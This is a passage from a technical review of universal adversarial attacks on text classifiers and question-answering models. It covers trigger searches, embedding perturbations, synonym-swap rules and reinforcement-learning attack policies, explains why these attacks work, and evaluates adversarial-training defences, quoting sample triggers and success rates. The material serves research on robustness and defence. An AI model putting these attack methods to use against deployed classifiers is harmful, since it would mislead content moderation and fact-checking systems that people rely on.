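Zhang and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on IMDB, a set of film reviews that average 234 words, compared with 17 in SST. The success rate fell to about 50%. But when they used the IMDB triggers on the SST classifier, the rate was 94% on positive reviews and 98% on negative ones. They attribute this to IMDB being the larger dataset, but the trigger for negative reviews contains the words "absolutely amazing enjoyable", praise that could also sway a human reader when added to a 17-word complaint.

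### Triggers that are themselves reviews

The same doubt is much more serious for *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, which adds two constraints to the gradient search. A filter accepts only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A second term penalises phrases that GPT-2 finds unlikely, so the search maximises

$$\text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

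Perplexity is the exponential of GPT-2's average loss per token. The constant 5 does not affect the ranking. A phrase with a perplexity of 20,000 loses about one unit. The search uses 100 candidates per position and a beam size of 5.

With three-word triggers, the constrained search lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive SST reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. The plain gradient search lowered it to about 0.09 on both. The constraints seem to help on positive reviews, which is odd because a constraint only removes options. The paper's other experiments suggest that results vary a lot from run to run. For example, adding the perplexity penalty to a random search lowered accuracy from 0.23 to 0.09, although the penalty has nothing to do with fooling the classifier. Differences of a few points between these methods therefore mean little.

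The triggers are grammatical, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" added to positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" added to negative ones. This search could use sentiment words, so the triggers also express opinions about a film. One attacked text begins "irredeemably disgusting garbage As surreal as a dream". A reader might take it for a mixed or sarcastic review, in which case classifying it as negative is not clearly a mistake. Adding "bad bad bad", which requires no search, causes about three-fifths of the same fall in accuracy.

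The reviews that withstood the trigger support the same conclusion. Some put the complaint first and the praise last, such as "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still". If so, it treats the trigger as another complaint outweighed by the praise at the end, which is a sensible way to read the combined text.

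In the attack's favour, most people would probably decide that twenty words of specific praise outweigh three words of abuse, and a good classifier should do the same. But nobody asked people to label the combined texts, so we can't read 0.04 as an error rate. The results for triggers without sentiment words are much more reliable evidence.

### When the trigger changes the right answer

Making triggers fluent tends to make this problem worse, because a phrase that reads like English often asserts something, and that assertion can contradict the review. A nonsense trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" can't contradict a review because it asserts nothing.

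On SNLI, Song and colleagues placed "he was jailed" before the second sentence, and accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90% to 0.06%. But a description of a man playing a guitar doesn't entail that he was jailed, so "entailment" is no longer the right answer. Their control experiment supports this reading, since the best of 256 random fluent phrases, chosen without gradients, also took accuracy on these pairs below 0.1%. The result for contradictions is more convincing, because adding a statement usually leaves a contradiction in place. Eight-word triggers lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs from 80% to 27%, while the best random phrase lowered it only to 43%.

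Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured how much a trigger's effectiveness depends on changing the claim's meaning. They attacked a fact checker built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Of the 18 strongest single-word triggers they found, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". The ten best triggers for turning "supports" into "refutes" lowered the F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060.

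They then repeated the search with a second model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and penalised words that changed the claim's meaning. Only one of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negation, and F1 fell only to 0.702, about a quarter of the original drop. The attack may have weakened partly because the search was harder, but the result is a good reason to distrust any result on inference or fact checking that ignores meaning. The other five combinations of correct and target label showed smaller effects, both before and after the change.

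Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write readable new claims around the trigger words. The fact checker's F1 score fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on the new ones. However, people often gave the new claims different labels from the intended ones, and some claims made little sense ("Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region"). GPT-2 also writes a different claim for each piece of evidence, so only the trigger words remain universal.

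### One vector for every token

A universal change to existing words adds no new statement to the text. For Gao and Oates, the fixed part is the shared vector **δ** that they add to every embedding. They look for the vector that solves

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(\mathbf{x}_i+\boldsymbol{\delta})) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

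where *yᵢ* is the correct label of text **x***ᵢ*. The search starts from zero, follows the gradient on one batch after another and shortens the vector whenever its length exceeds ε. It needs white-box access.

The target was BERT. On SST, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 82.3% with ε = 0.1 and to 58.5% with ε = 0.2, while a random vector of length 0.2 had no effect. On a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. The shift is small by one reasonable measure, since tokens in the SST experiment kept 84% of their five nearest neighbours on average with ε = 0.2. A vector found with a tenth of the training data was about as effective as one found with nine-tenths.

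Gao and Oates also tried learning a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. This did slightly less damage on SST than the shared vector, leaving accuracy at 60.8%. The best set of separate vectors must do at least as much damage as the best shared vector, because they could all be equal to it. The shared vector is probably easier to learn, since every token in every text helps to train it.

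Someone who submits a review controls only its text, so they can't apply **δ** directly to the classifier's embeddings. Gao and Oates turn the shifted embeddings back into words, but they give only five examples and no success rate. The examples come from a task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. In one, "the bears sniffed" becomes "a bears sniffed", and the classifier correctly switches to "unacceptable". In another, a semicolon replaces the full stop after "terry delighted", and the classifier wrongly switches to "acceptable". The evidence for a universal weakness in BERT's embedding space is strong, but there is hardly any evidence yet that an attacker could exploit it by changing the text.

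### Fixed rules for rewriting a text

Rewriting rules avoid this difficulty because they operate on the words themselves. Evolutionary search can find such rules without gradients by repeatedly making random variations on a set of rules and keeping those that cause the most errors. In 2019, a search of this kind outperformed random search and produced rules that fool classifiers with fewer than five changes to a text, each close to a misspelling. The same rules apply to any text. The altered text is readable, but a spelling checker may correct the apparent typing errors.

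Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, derived rules that replace whole words, such as "brilliant" with "brainy" in positive reviews. They used evolutionary search to select, from a pool of 63 models, six whose adversarial examples together worked best on the others. For each word in the training texts and each of its WordNet synonyms, they measured how far the swap moved the six models' combined scores away from the correct label, averaged over all the texts containing that word. To attack a new text, the attacker looks up its words and applies the strongest rules until 30% of the words have changed. The attacker needs similar training data and their own models, but sends no queries to the target.

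Averaged over the 63 models, the rules succeeded on 87.7% of MR reviews and 69.0% of AG News items. PWWS, which runs a new search for each text, reached 92.0% and 69.1%, using 98 and 176 queries per text. The rules succeeded less often against BERT and its relatives, at 58.3% on MR and 33.0% on AG News. Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for SNLI and tested the new rules on three models from outside the pool. The new rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, within about two percentage points of TextFooler.

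Validity is again the weak point, because a fixed rule applies regardless of context. In the AG News examples, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" becomes "Nortel Web". These phrases are odd, but a reader would still recognise the topic, so the label is still correct. In the MR film reviews, one rule changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes the opinion less favourable. The attack's success rate on MR may therefore overstate how often the classifier is actually wrong.

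### A policy for choosing synonyms

In *A universal adversarial policy for text classifiers*, Maimon and Rokach (2022) argue that adding the same words to different texts produces noticeably unnatural results. They instead use the same policy for every text. The policy is a trained program that selects synonym replacements for whatever text it receives. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying replacements on many texts and receiving rewards for good choices. After training on as few as 500 texts, the policy could efficiently find adversarial examples for new ones. Their published code sets 25,000 practice rounds for 500 texts, or about 50 per text. They attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers of film reviews, toxic comments and medical texts, and a BERT classifier of sentence pairs.

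The attack doesn't require gradients, but the attacker has to run the policy on every text. The policy shortens the search for each text but doesn't eliminate it, so the code compares the attack with TextFooler and PWWS on the number of queries as well as success. The validity of the altered texts depends on the synonyms. The code's version of TextFooler uses the stricter similarity threshold that Morris and colleagues proposed, which should exclude some of the worst substitutes.

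Some evidence suggests that policies carry over to other settings. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that a policy learned in a similar way also worked on datasets it had not seen. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) extends the idea to paraphrases and describes its policies as universal because the examples they generate are useful for training several classifiers. On the five-grade version of SST, however, training on these examples raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points, which gives little indication of how often the paraphrases would fool a classifier.

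A policy is harder to share than a trigger because its users must run a program instead of pasting three words. But it leaves no common phrase in the attacked texts, so a defender can't stop it by blocking a known string.

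## Why one trigger works on many inputs and models

Adding "nobody" ruined the accuracy of three SNLI classifiers on entailment pairs, although the search had used the gradients of only two of them. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why one trigger can affect so many inputs and models. The first is that the training data ties certain words to certain labels, in which case the remedy is to rebalance the data. The second is that the weakness comes from the design of the network and the pretrained embeddings that many networks share, which would make the choice of model the main defence. The third is that a trigger moves the model's internal representation of almost any text towards the wrong label, so a defender should try to change how the model arranges its representations.

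### Words tied to a label

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(word, label) = \log\frac{p(word, label)}{p(word)\,p(label)}$$

Suppose a training set has 30,000 second sentences, 10,000 for each of the three labels. "Nobody" occurs in 100 of them, and 90 of those are contradictions. The fraction is (90/30,000) ÷ (100/30,000 × 1/3) = 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 0.99. A word spread evenly over the labels scores 0. But a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, scores log 3 = 1.10, which is more than "nobody". To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each word's count under every label, which here gives "nobody" a score of 0.35 and the one-off word a score of 0.007.

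They then ranked all the words in SNLI's second sentences by PMI. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and the nine other triggers they examined for that label were all in the top 3%. Eight of the ten triggers for the neutral label were in the top 2%. The entailment triggers generally ranked lower, with only five of ten in the top 5%.

High-PMI words also work as triggers without any search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" before the second sentence cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. "No" is weak evidence because it can turn the sentence into a real contradiction, but "tv" doesn't negate anything. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's second sentences to fit a given label, and probably reused a few stock ideas for contradictions, such as people sleeping or watching television.

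Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found triggers without using any SNLI text. They used gradients to build strings of words that the model assigned to a label with high confidence, then searched for triggers on those strings. In one version they left out the first sentence of each pair and still found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which reduced the ESIM model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 1%. The triggers therefore don't depend on how the model compares the two sentences, which is what one would expect if single words in the second sentence predict the label.

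Triggers rarely make a model predict entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't raise the overlap for every pair. Singla and colleagues report an apparent exception, in which words typical of entailment lower accuracy on contradictions from 91% to under 10%, but they have probably swapped the labels, because their model's accuracy is 91% on entailment pairs and 79% on contradictions. When they searched for triggers to turn contradictions into entailments, the ones they found left accuracy at 64% or more.

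### What word counts leave unexplained

Word counts explain less of the attack's success on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Wallace and colleagues counted which words occur within four tokens of the answers to each type of question, and built phrases from the ten with the highest PMI. For "where" questions, the best of 20 such phrases made the system return "new york" 20% of the time. Inserting the answer alone worked 17% of the time, and the trigger found by gradient search worked over 40% of the time. For "why" questions, the phrase built from counts never worked, while the trigger found by search worked 32% of the time. Shuffling the words of that trigger lowered its success rate to an average of 2%, an effect of word order that word counts can't explain.

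The system seems to select text of the right type for the question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded on 96% of "why" questions and on all the others. The system may well have learned to select text this way from its training data, so the result is evidence against simple word associations as the explanation, but not against the training data as a whole.

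Counts also explain only part of the damage to classifiers. Yuan and colleagues made a second set of word-replacement rules using PMI alone. These succeeded on 79% of MR film reviews, compared with 88% for the rules derived from models. The gap was wider on AG News, where they succeeded on 40% of items, compared with 69%. In the terms-of-service experiment, words chosen for their association with fair clauses did much less damage than the same number of tokens found by search.

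A word can also be associated with a label without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for reliance by having a language model remove a suspicious feature from a text while keeping the correct label unchanged, then measuring how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but drawn from more kinds of text, BERT relied on nine of the ten features tested and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplies the odds of the associated label by ten.

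On film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 features that could be tested. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the explanation from SNLI doesn't simply carry over to sentiment. A word such as "dull" is associated with negative reviews because it expresses a negative opinion, and an edit that keeps the opinion should not change the prediction.

If word associations are the cause, the defence is to stop the model from learning them. The best method that Ravuru and Srivastava tried on BERT gives less weight to training examples that can be classified from the suspicious features alone. It raised accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, and lowered it by at most 1.2 points on MNLI. HANS contains no triggers, so it is still unclear how much the method protects against them.

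### Architecture and shared embeddings

Models trained on the same data can differ greatly in how easily a trigger fools them. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues compared LSTMs, CNNs and networks with one layer of self-attention, in which each token's representation is a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the text. They combined each design with several kinds of embedding and kept the pretrained embeddings fixed during training.

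Li and colleagues also introduced an attack that needs only one example, which can be any text outside the target class. An attacker could write it by hand, though they used the first suitable text from the test set. The gradient from a single text is unreliable, so they make ten altered copies of its embeddings, either by adding a little random noise or by scaling them towards zero in even steps. They then average the ten gradients and use the result to score the vocabulary, as Wallace and colleagues do in their search.

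In most cases this attack was at least half as successful as the ordinary search. On SST the two methods shared 16 of 21 trigger words, which suggests that words that fool the model on one review tend to fool it on others. But the attack failed completely against some CNNs that the ordinary search defeated.

The table shows the percentage of texts from other classes that the model assigned to the target label under the ordinary search. Yelp is a collection of customer reviews, and GloVe is a widely used set of pretrained word embeddings.

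| Dataset | Embeddings | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Not pretrained | 53 | 100 | 43 |
| SST | GloVe | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| SST | BERT | 43 | 25 | 16 |
| Yelp | Not pretrained | 55 | 100 | 15 |
| Yelp | GloVe | 81 | 91 | 97 |
| Yelp | BERT | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| AG News | Not pretrained | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| AG News | GloVe | 30 | 88 | 0 |
| AG News | BERT | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without pretrained embeddings, the results support Li and colleagues' conclusion that CNNs and LSTMs are more vulnerable than self-attention models. With GloVe, however, the self-attention model failed almost completely on both sets of reviews. The weakness of CNNs fits their design, because a trigger that produces a very high value in a filter overrides whatever that filter found in the review. The CNN in these tests had 24 filters, compared with 300 in Kim's, which may have made it unusually easy to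 control.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-attention to its resistance to words associated with a label. The five SST words with the highest PMI never fooled the self-attention model, while each fooled the CNN on 10% to 50% of reviews. But the ordinary search still fooled the self-attention model 43% of the time, partly with words associated with the opposite class. "Mess", for example, occurs 30 times in the training data but only once in the class it was meant to produce, so something other than word counts must make such a trigger work. Self-attention also does not give general protection against misleading associations, since BERT is built on it and relied on nine of the ten features that Ravuru and Srivastava tested.

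Shared embeddings help explain why a trigger made for one model works on another. On Yelp, a trigger made for an LSTM with FastText embeddings was 80% as successful against a CNN with FastText as a trigger made for that CNN. The LSTM trigger failed completely against a CNN with GloVe embeddings. On SST, though, triggers transferred easily between FastText and GloVe models but hardly at all to models with BERT embeddings.

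Yuan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which factors matter. They started with two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, and measured how far the transfer rate between them fell when one factor changed. For PWWS attacks on AG News, changing how the model splits text into tokens lowered the rate by 29 percentage points, changing the architecture by 20, the embeddings by 9 and the number of layers by 7. Their attacks replace words in individual texts and may depend less on the embeddings than triggers do. Li and colleagues also froze their embeddings, which probably keeps models that share them more alike.

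Transfer between models isn't symmetric. Adversarial examples made for LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19% of the time, while examples made for BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-family models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words has less effect.

Some of the words in a trigger may help only against the model used to find it. When Wallace and colleagues moved their "where" trigger to a question-answering system with ELMo embeddings, its success rate fell from 47% to 6%. Repeating the search with two copies of the original system raised the rate on the ELMo system to 31%, and deleting the less useful words raised it to 51%. Triggers can also transfer between datasets. Song and colleagues made fluent triggers for an SST classifier and tested them on a classifier trained on the longer IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell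 by 18 to 34 points.

If shared embeddings are the cause, a defender could adjust them during training or keep them private, but *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020) suggests that adjusting them may not be enough. Its attacker knows the public embedding model but can only query the classifier built on it. With GloVe, word replacements succeeded on 97% of film reviews and 80% of news articles, and fine-tuning the embeddings did not stop the attacks. However, the paper's evidence that shared embeddings increase the risk is a comparison with older attacks on other models. Another of its attacks shortened real news articles, which made a BERT-based detector classify 78% of them as fake, and that weakness could just as well come from the training data.

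### Where a trigger lies in embedding space

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a nonsense trigger works because the model represents it much like meaningful text of the kind the attacker wants. The paper's attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4% with five tokens and to 0.4% with ten.

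These results show that the attack works, but they are not evidence for the geometric explanation. Subhash and colleagues tested that explanation only on text generation with GPT-2. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer representations of each sentence into one list of 768 numbers, then compressed the lists with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring lists together. The racist trigger from Wallace and colleagues ended up close to racist sentences and far from sentences about climate change.

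This evidence is suggestive at best. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances. The trigger also contains a word for a racial group, which could place it near other text about race even if the explanation is wrong. When the researchers repeated the test with triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth text, the triggers were close to sentences on both sides of each argument. So the method seems better at detecting a trigger's topic than at detecting what the trigger makes the model say.

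A classifier's last layer computes the label from the final representation, so any trigger that changes the label must have moved that representation across a decision boundary. This doesn't explain why the same words move so many different texts in the same direction. The shared vector that Gao and Oates found in BERT is one such direction.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a more exact account. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If feature *i* is present with strength *aᵢ* and has direction **v***ᵢ*, the network's reading for feature *j* is

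$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

When the directions for two features overlap, the presence of one feature changes the reading for the other, which is called interference. For example, if the directions for "technical term" and "negative opinion" have a dot product of 0.3, a technical term of strength 2 adds 0.6 to the reading for "negative opinion", even though the term expresses no negative opinion. Ordinary texts contain few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can choose inputs whose interference adds up.

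In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues used gradient search to find attacks that almost matched those they calculated from the directions (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' directions became more alike. They found similar patterns in image classifiers but did not test text. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about half as much interference in adversarially trained models, so adversarial training is the natural defence if interference is the cause.

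### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, and that networks trained on similar data arrange them similarly. Li and colleagues' results show that no single factor is enough. On AG News without pretrained embeddings, the search succeeded on 100% of texts with the CNN but only 2% with self-attention, so the data can't be the whole cause. Giving the self-attention model GloVe embeddings raised the rate from 15% to 97% on Yelp but left it near zero on AG News, so embeddings don't fully explain it either.

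A better experiment would vary the training data, embeddings and architecture separately. Researchers could train CNNs and self-attention models on SNLI and on a rebalanced version in which no word predicts a label, once with shared embeddings and once with embeddings learned separately for each model. They would run the same search on every model, excluding words that change the correct answer, then test each trigger on all the other models. If word associations are the main cause, rebalancing should stop triggers from working on any of the models. If shared embeddings are the main cause of transfer, learning them separately should leave each model vulnerable to its own triggers but much less vulnerable to those found on other models.

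The geometric explanation needs a different test, because every model has some arrangement of features. Researchers could use the measured directions to predict which words will work as triggers before running any search. They could also delete a suspect direction from the representation and check whether triggers stop working while clean accuracy holds. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this kind of deletion on the features they had identified, but did not test it against triggers. Accuracy on SNLI fell by about 18 points for BERT and only 2 for RoBERTa, so in BERT at least, the directions behind the misleading features also seem to carry information that the model needs to answer correctly.

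## Adversarial training

A classifier that labels an enthusiastic film review negative because the review begins with "zoning tapping fiennes" has learned to rely on words unrelated to the film's quality. Adversarial training addresses this by training the model on attacked texts with their correct labels until it stops relying on such words.

The case for this defence is strong. In SNLI, "nobody" does predict contradiction, so ordinary training gives the model no incentive to ignore the word where it doesn't belong. Attacked texts with the right labels provide one. The defence adds no computation when the classifier is in use, doesn't need to detect attacks, and doesn't depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. It could help whichever explanation of triggers is right, because the attacked texts weaken the link between a word and a label, and adversarial training also seems to reduce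 interference between features. Studies of synonym encoding and random masking use it as a baseline.

### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training texts. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give the standard objective for adversarial training, which minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

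Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* is the correct label of text *x*, and *S* is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's choice of the most damaging change δ for each text. The outer minimum is the defender's choice of parameters. A universal attacker has to choose one change for all texts, so the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

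Suppose there are two reviews and two possible triggers. Trigger A causes a loss of 3.0 on the first review and 0.2 on the second, while trigger B causes losses of 0.2 and 2.0. An attacker who can choose a trigger for each review achieves an average loss of (3.0 + 2.0)/2 = 2.5. A universal attacker, who must use the same trigger on both, does best with A, which averages 1.6.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that the loss under universal attack is never larger than the loss under input-specific attack, because an attacker who may choose a change for each input can always choose the same one every time. A model that withstands every input-specific attack from some set of changes therefore withstands every universal attack from that set. The guarantee does not extend to other sets, so a model that resists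 TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, may still be vulnerable to a trigger that adds three words at the front.

Training against input-specific attacks also prepares the model for much stronger attacks than a universal attacker can make, which can lower clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy for image classifiers by training on shared perturbations. They divided each batch of training images into groups of up to 64, found one pattern per group that raised the group's average loss, and trained on the altered images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a universal pattern had to change pixel values by up to 14.9 (out of 255) to cause 75% errors before shared training and by up to 44.1 afterwards. Clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training was also effective, though at the same clean accuracy the changes needed to cause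 75% errors were about 5 smaller than with shared training.

Their explanation for this success probably applies to triggers too. An attacker who knows the image can erase details that reveal its class, but a universal pattern can only add misleading structure. A trigger likewise leaves the review's own words in place, so the model only has to learn to discount the added words.

### Adding stored attacks to the training data

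In the simplest form of adversarial training, the defender trains a classifier, attacks its training texts, adds the successful attacks to the data with their original labels, and trains again. The model learns from texts with triggers only if the added examples include them, and examples from TextFooler contain only replaced words.

The usual test of this procedure is too easy because it uses only the attack the model was retrained on. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that most earlier studies tested this way, including those that introduced TextFooler and PWWS, and call the resulting improvement "hardly surprising".

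Training a model on a small set of universal attacks may give it little protection. In an early experiment with images, researchers computed ten universal patterns for a network, added them to about half of its training images and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data). A newly computed pattern still changed the network's labels for 76% of images, compared with 94% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new patterns, the figure rose to 80%. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that in such experiments the model overfits to the stored patterns, which stay the same while its parameters change.

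### Generating attacks during training

The remedy is to keep producing new attacks against the current model, but this is slow for text. TextFooler runs the classifier once for every word just to decide which words to replace first. Yoo and Qi designed a cheaper synonym attack, which they call A2T, for "attacking to training". It saves work in four ways:

- It ranks all the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
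- It looks up synonyms in a list of nearest neighbours computed in advance.
- It checks that the meaning has survived with DistilBERT, which needs a tenth of the memory of the model that TextFooler uses.
- It produces altered versions of only 20% of the training texts in each epoch.

Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took about 6,000 seconds with A2T and 17,300 with TextFooler. Changing only TextFooler's word ranking to use gradients cut its time to 8,800 seconds, so the ranking method accounts for most of the difference.

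Training starts with one epoch on unaltered texts, then three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the data and attacks one text after another until it has enough successes. It then trains the model on the original and altered texts together, minimising the sum of the two losses. The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracy, in per cent, for BERT before and after this training. Yoo and Qi ran each attack from scratch against each model.

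| Dataset | A2T | TextFooler | PWWS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 87.5 → 70.9 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| MR | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 85.4 → 85.6 |
| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 96.3 → 96.7 |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 98.5 → 97.5 | 90.3 → 90.2 |

The training worked well against A2T and barely reduced clean accuracy. It helped noticeably against the other two attacks only on IMDB, although they also replace words with synonyms. This may be partly because A2T limits changes of meaning more strictly, so the training covers a smaller set of changes than TextFooler can make.

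Another of their tests shows that old attacks can be a misleading measure of robustness. They took 1,000 Yelp reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model labelled 87% of them correctly. Yet when TextFooler searched for new changes to use against the trained model, it succeeded 58% of the time, slightly more often than against the ordinary one.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version that takes its candidate replacement words from BERT. It lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. BERT's words fit the sentence but can change its meaning, and the model then trains on a wrong label. Training on triggers carries the same risk, because a defender who puts "nobody" in front of SNLI sentences and keeps the label "entailment" may teach the model to ignore real negation.

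A2T never adds words, so the model never sees a trigger, and Yoo and Qi did not test it against one.

### Perturbing the embeddings

FreeLB avoids the search for words altogether by shifting the embeddings of the training texts. For each batch, it starts from a small random shift **δ** and repeats the following steps *K* times:

1. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute the loss.
2. Use one backward pass to obtain two gradients, one for the model's parameters and one for the shift.
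3. Store the parameter gradient, and move the shift in the direction that raises the loss.

The third step changes the shift according to

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon}\left[\boldsymbol{\delta}_t + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|}\right]$$

where **g** is the gradient for the shift, α is the step size and Π shortens the shift if its length exceeds ε. After *K* steps, FreeLB averages the stored gradients and updates the parameters once. Standard adversarial training uses only the final, most damaging shift for this update and discards the parameter gradients from the steps before it. FreeLB, like some earlier methods, uses the gradients from every step, which has the same effect as training on a batch *K* times as large.

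Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They did not test it against altered texts, but they found that it made the loss less sensitive to small shifts. On one GLUE task, the largest increase in loss that a 2,000-step search found near a typical text fell from 0.00051 to 0.00030. Both increases are far too small to change a label, so this is weak evidence that FreeLB resists real attacks.

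"FreeLB: Enhanced Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding" argues that an attacker who can shift embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who has to use real words. This is true only of changes within the limit ε, and a synonym's embedding may lie further away. An added trigger brings new tokens instead of shifting existing ones, so FreeLB never trains the model on a trigger. FreeLB is a much better match for the shared vector of Gao and Oates, which does shift the embeddings. If ε is large enough to include that vector, FreeLB trains against a shift at least as harmful.

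Researchers still use FreeLB, but each update takes *K* passes through the model. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a language-processing competition, reports the same score with FreeLB as with a method that keeps predictions consistent and needs less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

### Combining several kinds of change

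If a model resists only the kinds of change it was trained on, one response is to train it on more kinds. *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines paraphrases, synonyms and shifted embeddings. It rewrites whole phrases of a training text, discards clumsy results and replaces 35% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet. It then trains the model on one of these versions in place of the original, while shifting the embeddings much as FreeLB does. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's last-layer representation of the new version close to that of the original.

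With MPAT, BERT's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews rose from 59% to 85% under PWWS, from 44% to 86% under TextFooler, and from 11% to 80% under an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly. The paper's accuracies and success rates are slightly inconsistent with each other, so small differences between methods mean little, but these gains are too large for the inconsistency to matter.

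Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of MPAT separately. PWWS succeeded on 76% of IMDB reviews against an ordinary LSTM. Training with shifted embeddings alone left the rate at 77%, paraphrases alone lowered it to 56%, and synonyms alone lowered it to 12%, close to the 10% for the full method. Nearly all the protection therefore came from training on the kind of change that PWWS makes, using the same source of synonyms. The attack that uses BERT draws its words from elsewhere, so the benefit does extend to other ways of choosing replacements. Zhang and colleagues tested only replacement attacks, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to added words. To defend against triggers, MPAT would probably need a fourth kind of training text, with triggers added.

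### Retraining on new triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* describes an experiment that does train on triggers and replaces them as the model changes. The researchers trained a sentiment classifier on SST, then ran 100 rounds of attack and defence, which took about two hours. In each round, they searched for triggers that would make the current model classify negative reviews as positive, put them at the start of randomly chosen training texts, kept the correct labels and trained for up to five epochs. They tried three mixtures of training texts.

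| Training texts | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| Original texts, plus copies of 60% with triggers | 78.7 | 32.9 |
| Original texts, plus copies of all with triggers | 78.0 | 32.9 |
| Only texts with triggers | 83.9 | 48.8 |

The abstract gives the improvement in accuracy under attack as 0.12 to 0.48, but the 0.12 comes from a separate attack with grammatical triggers. In the retraining experiment, accuracy under attack started at 0.03. The best setting lowered the attack success rate from about 96% to 42%. This is a large improvement, but the trigger still works on about two in five of the reviews the model would otherwise classify correctly.

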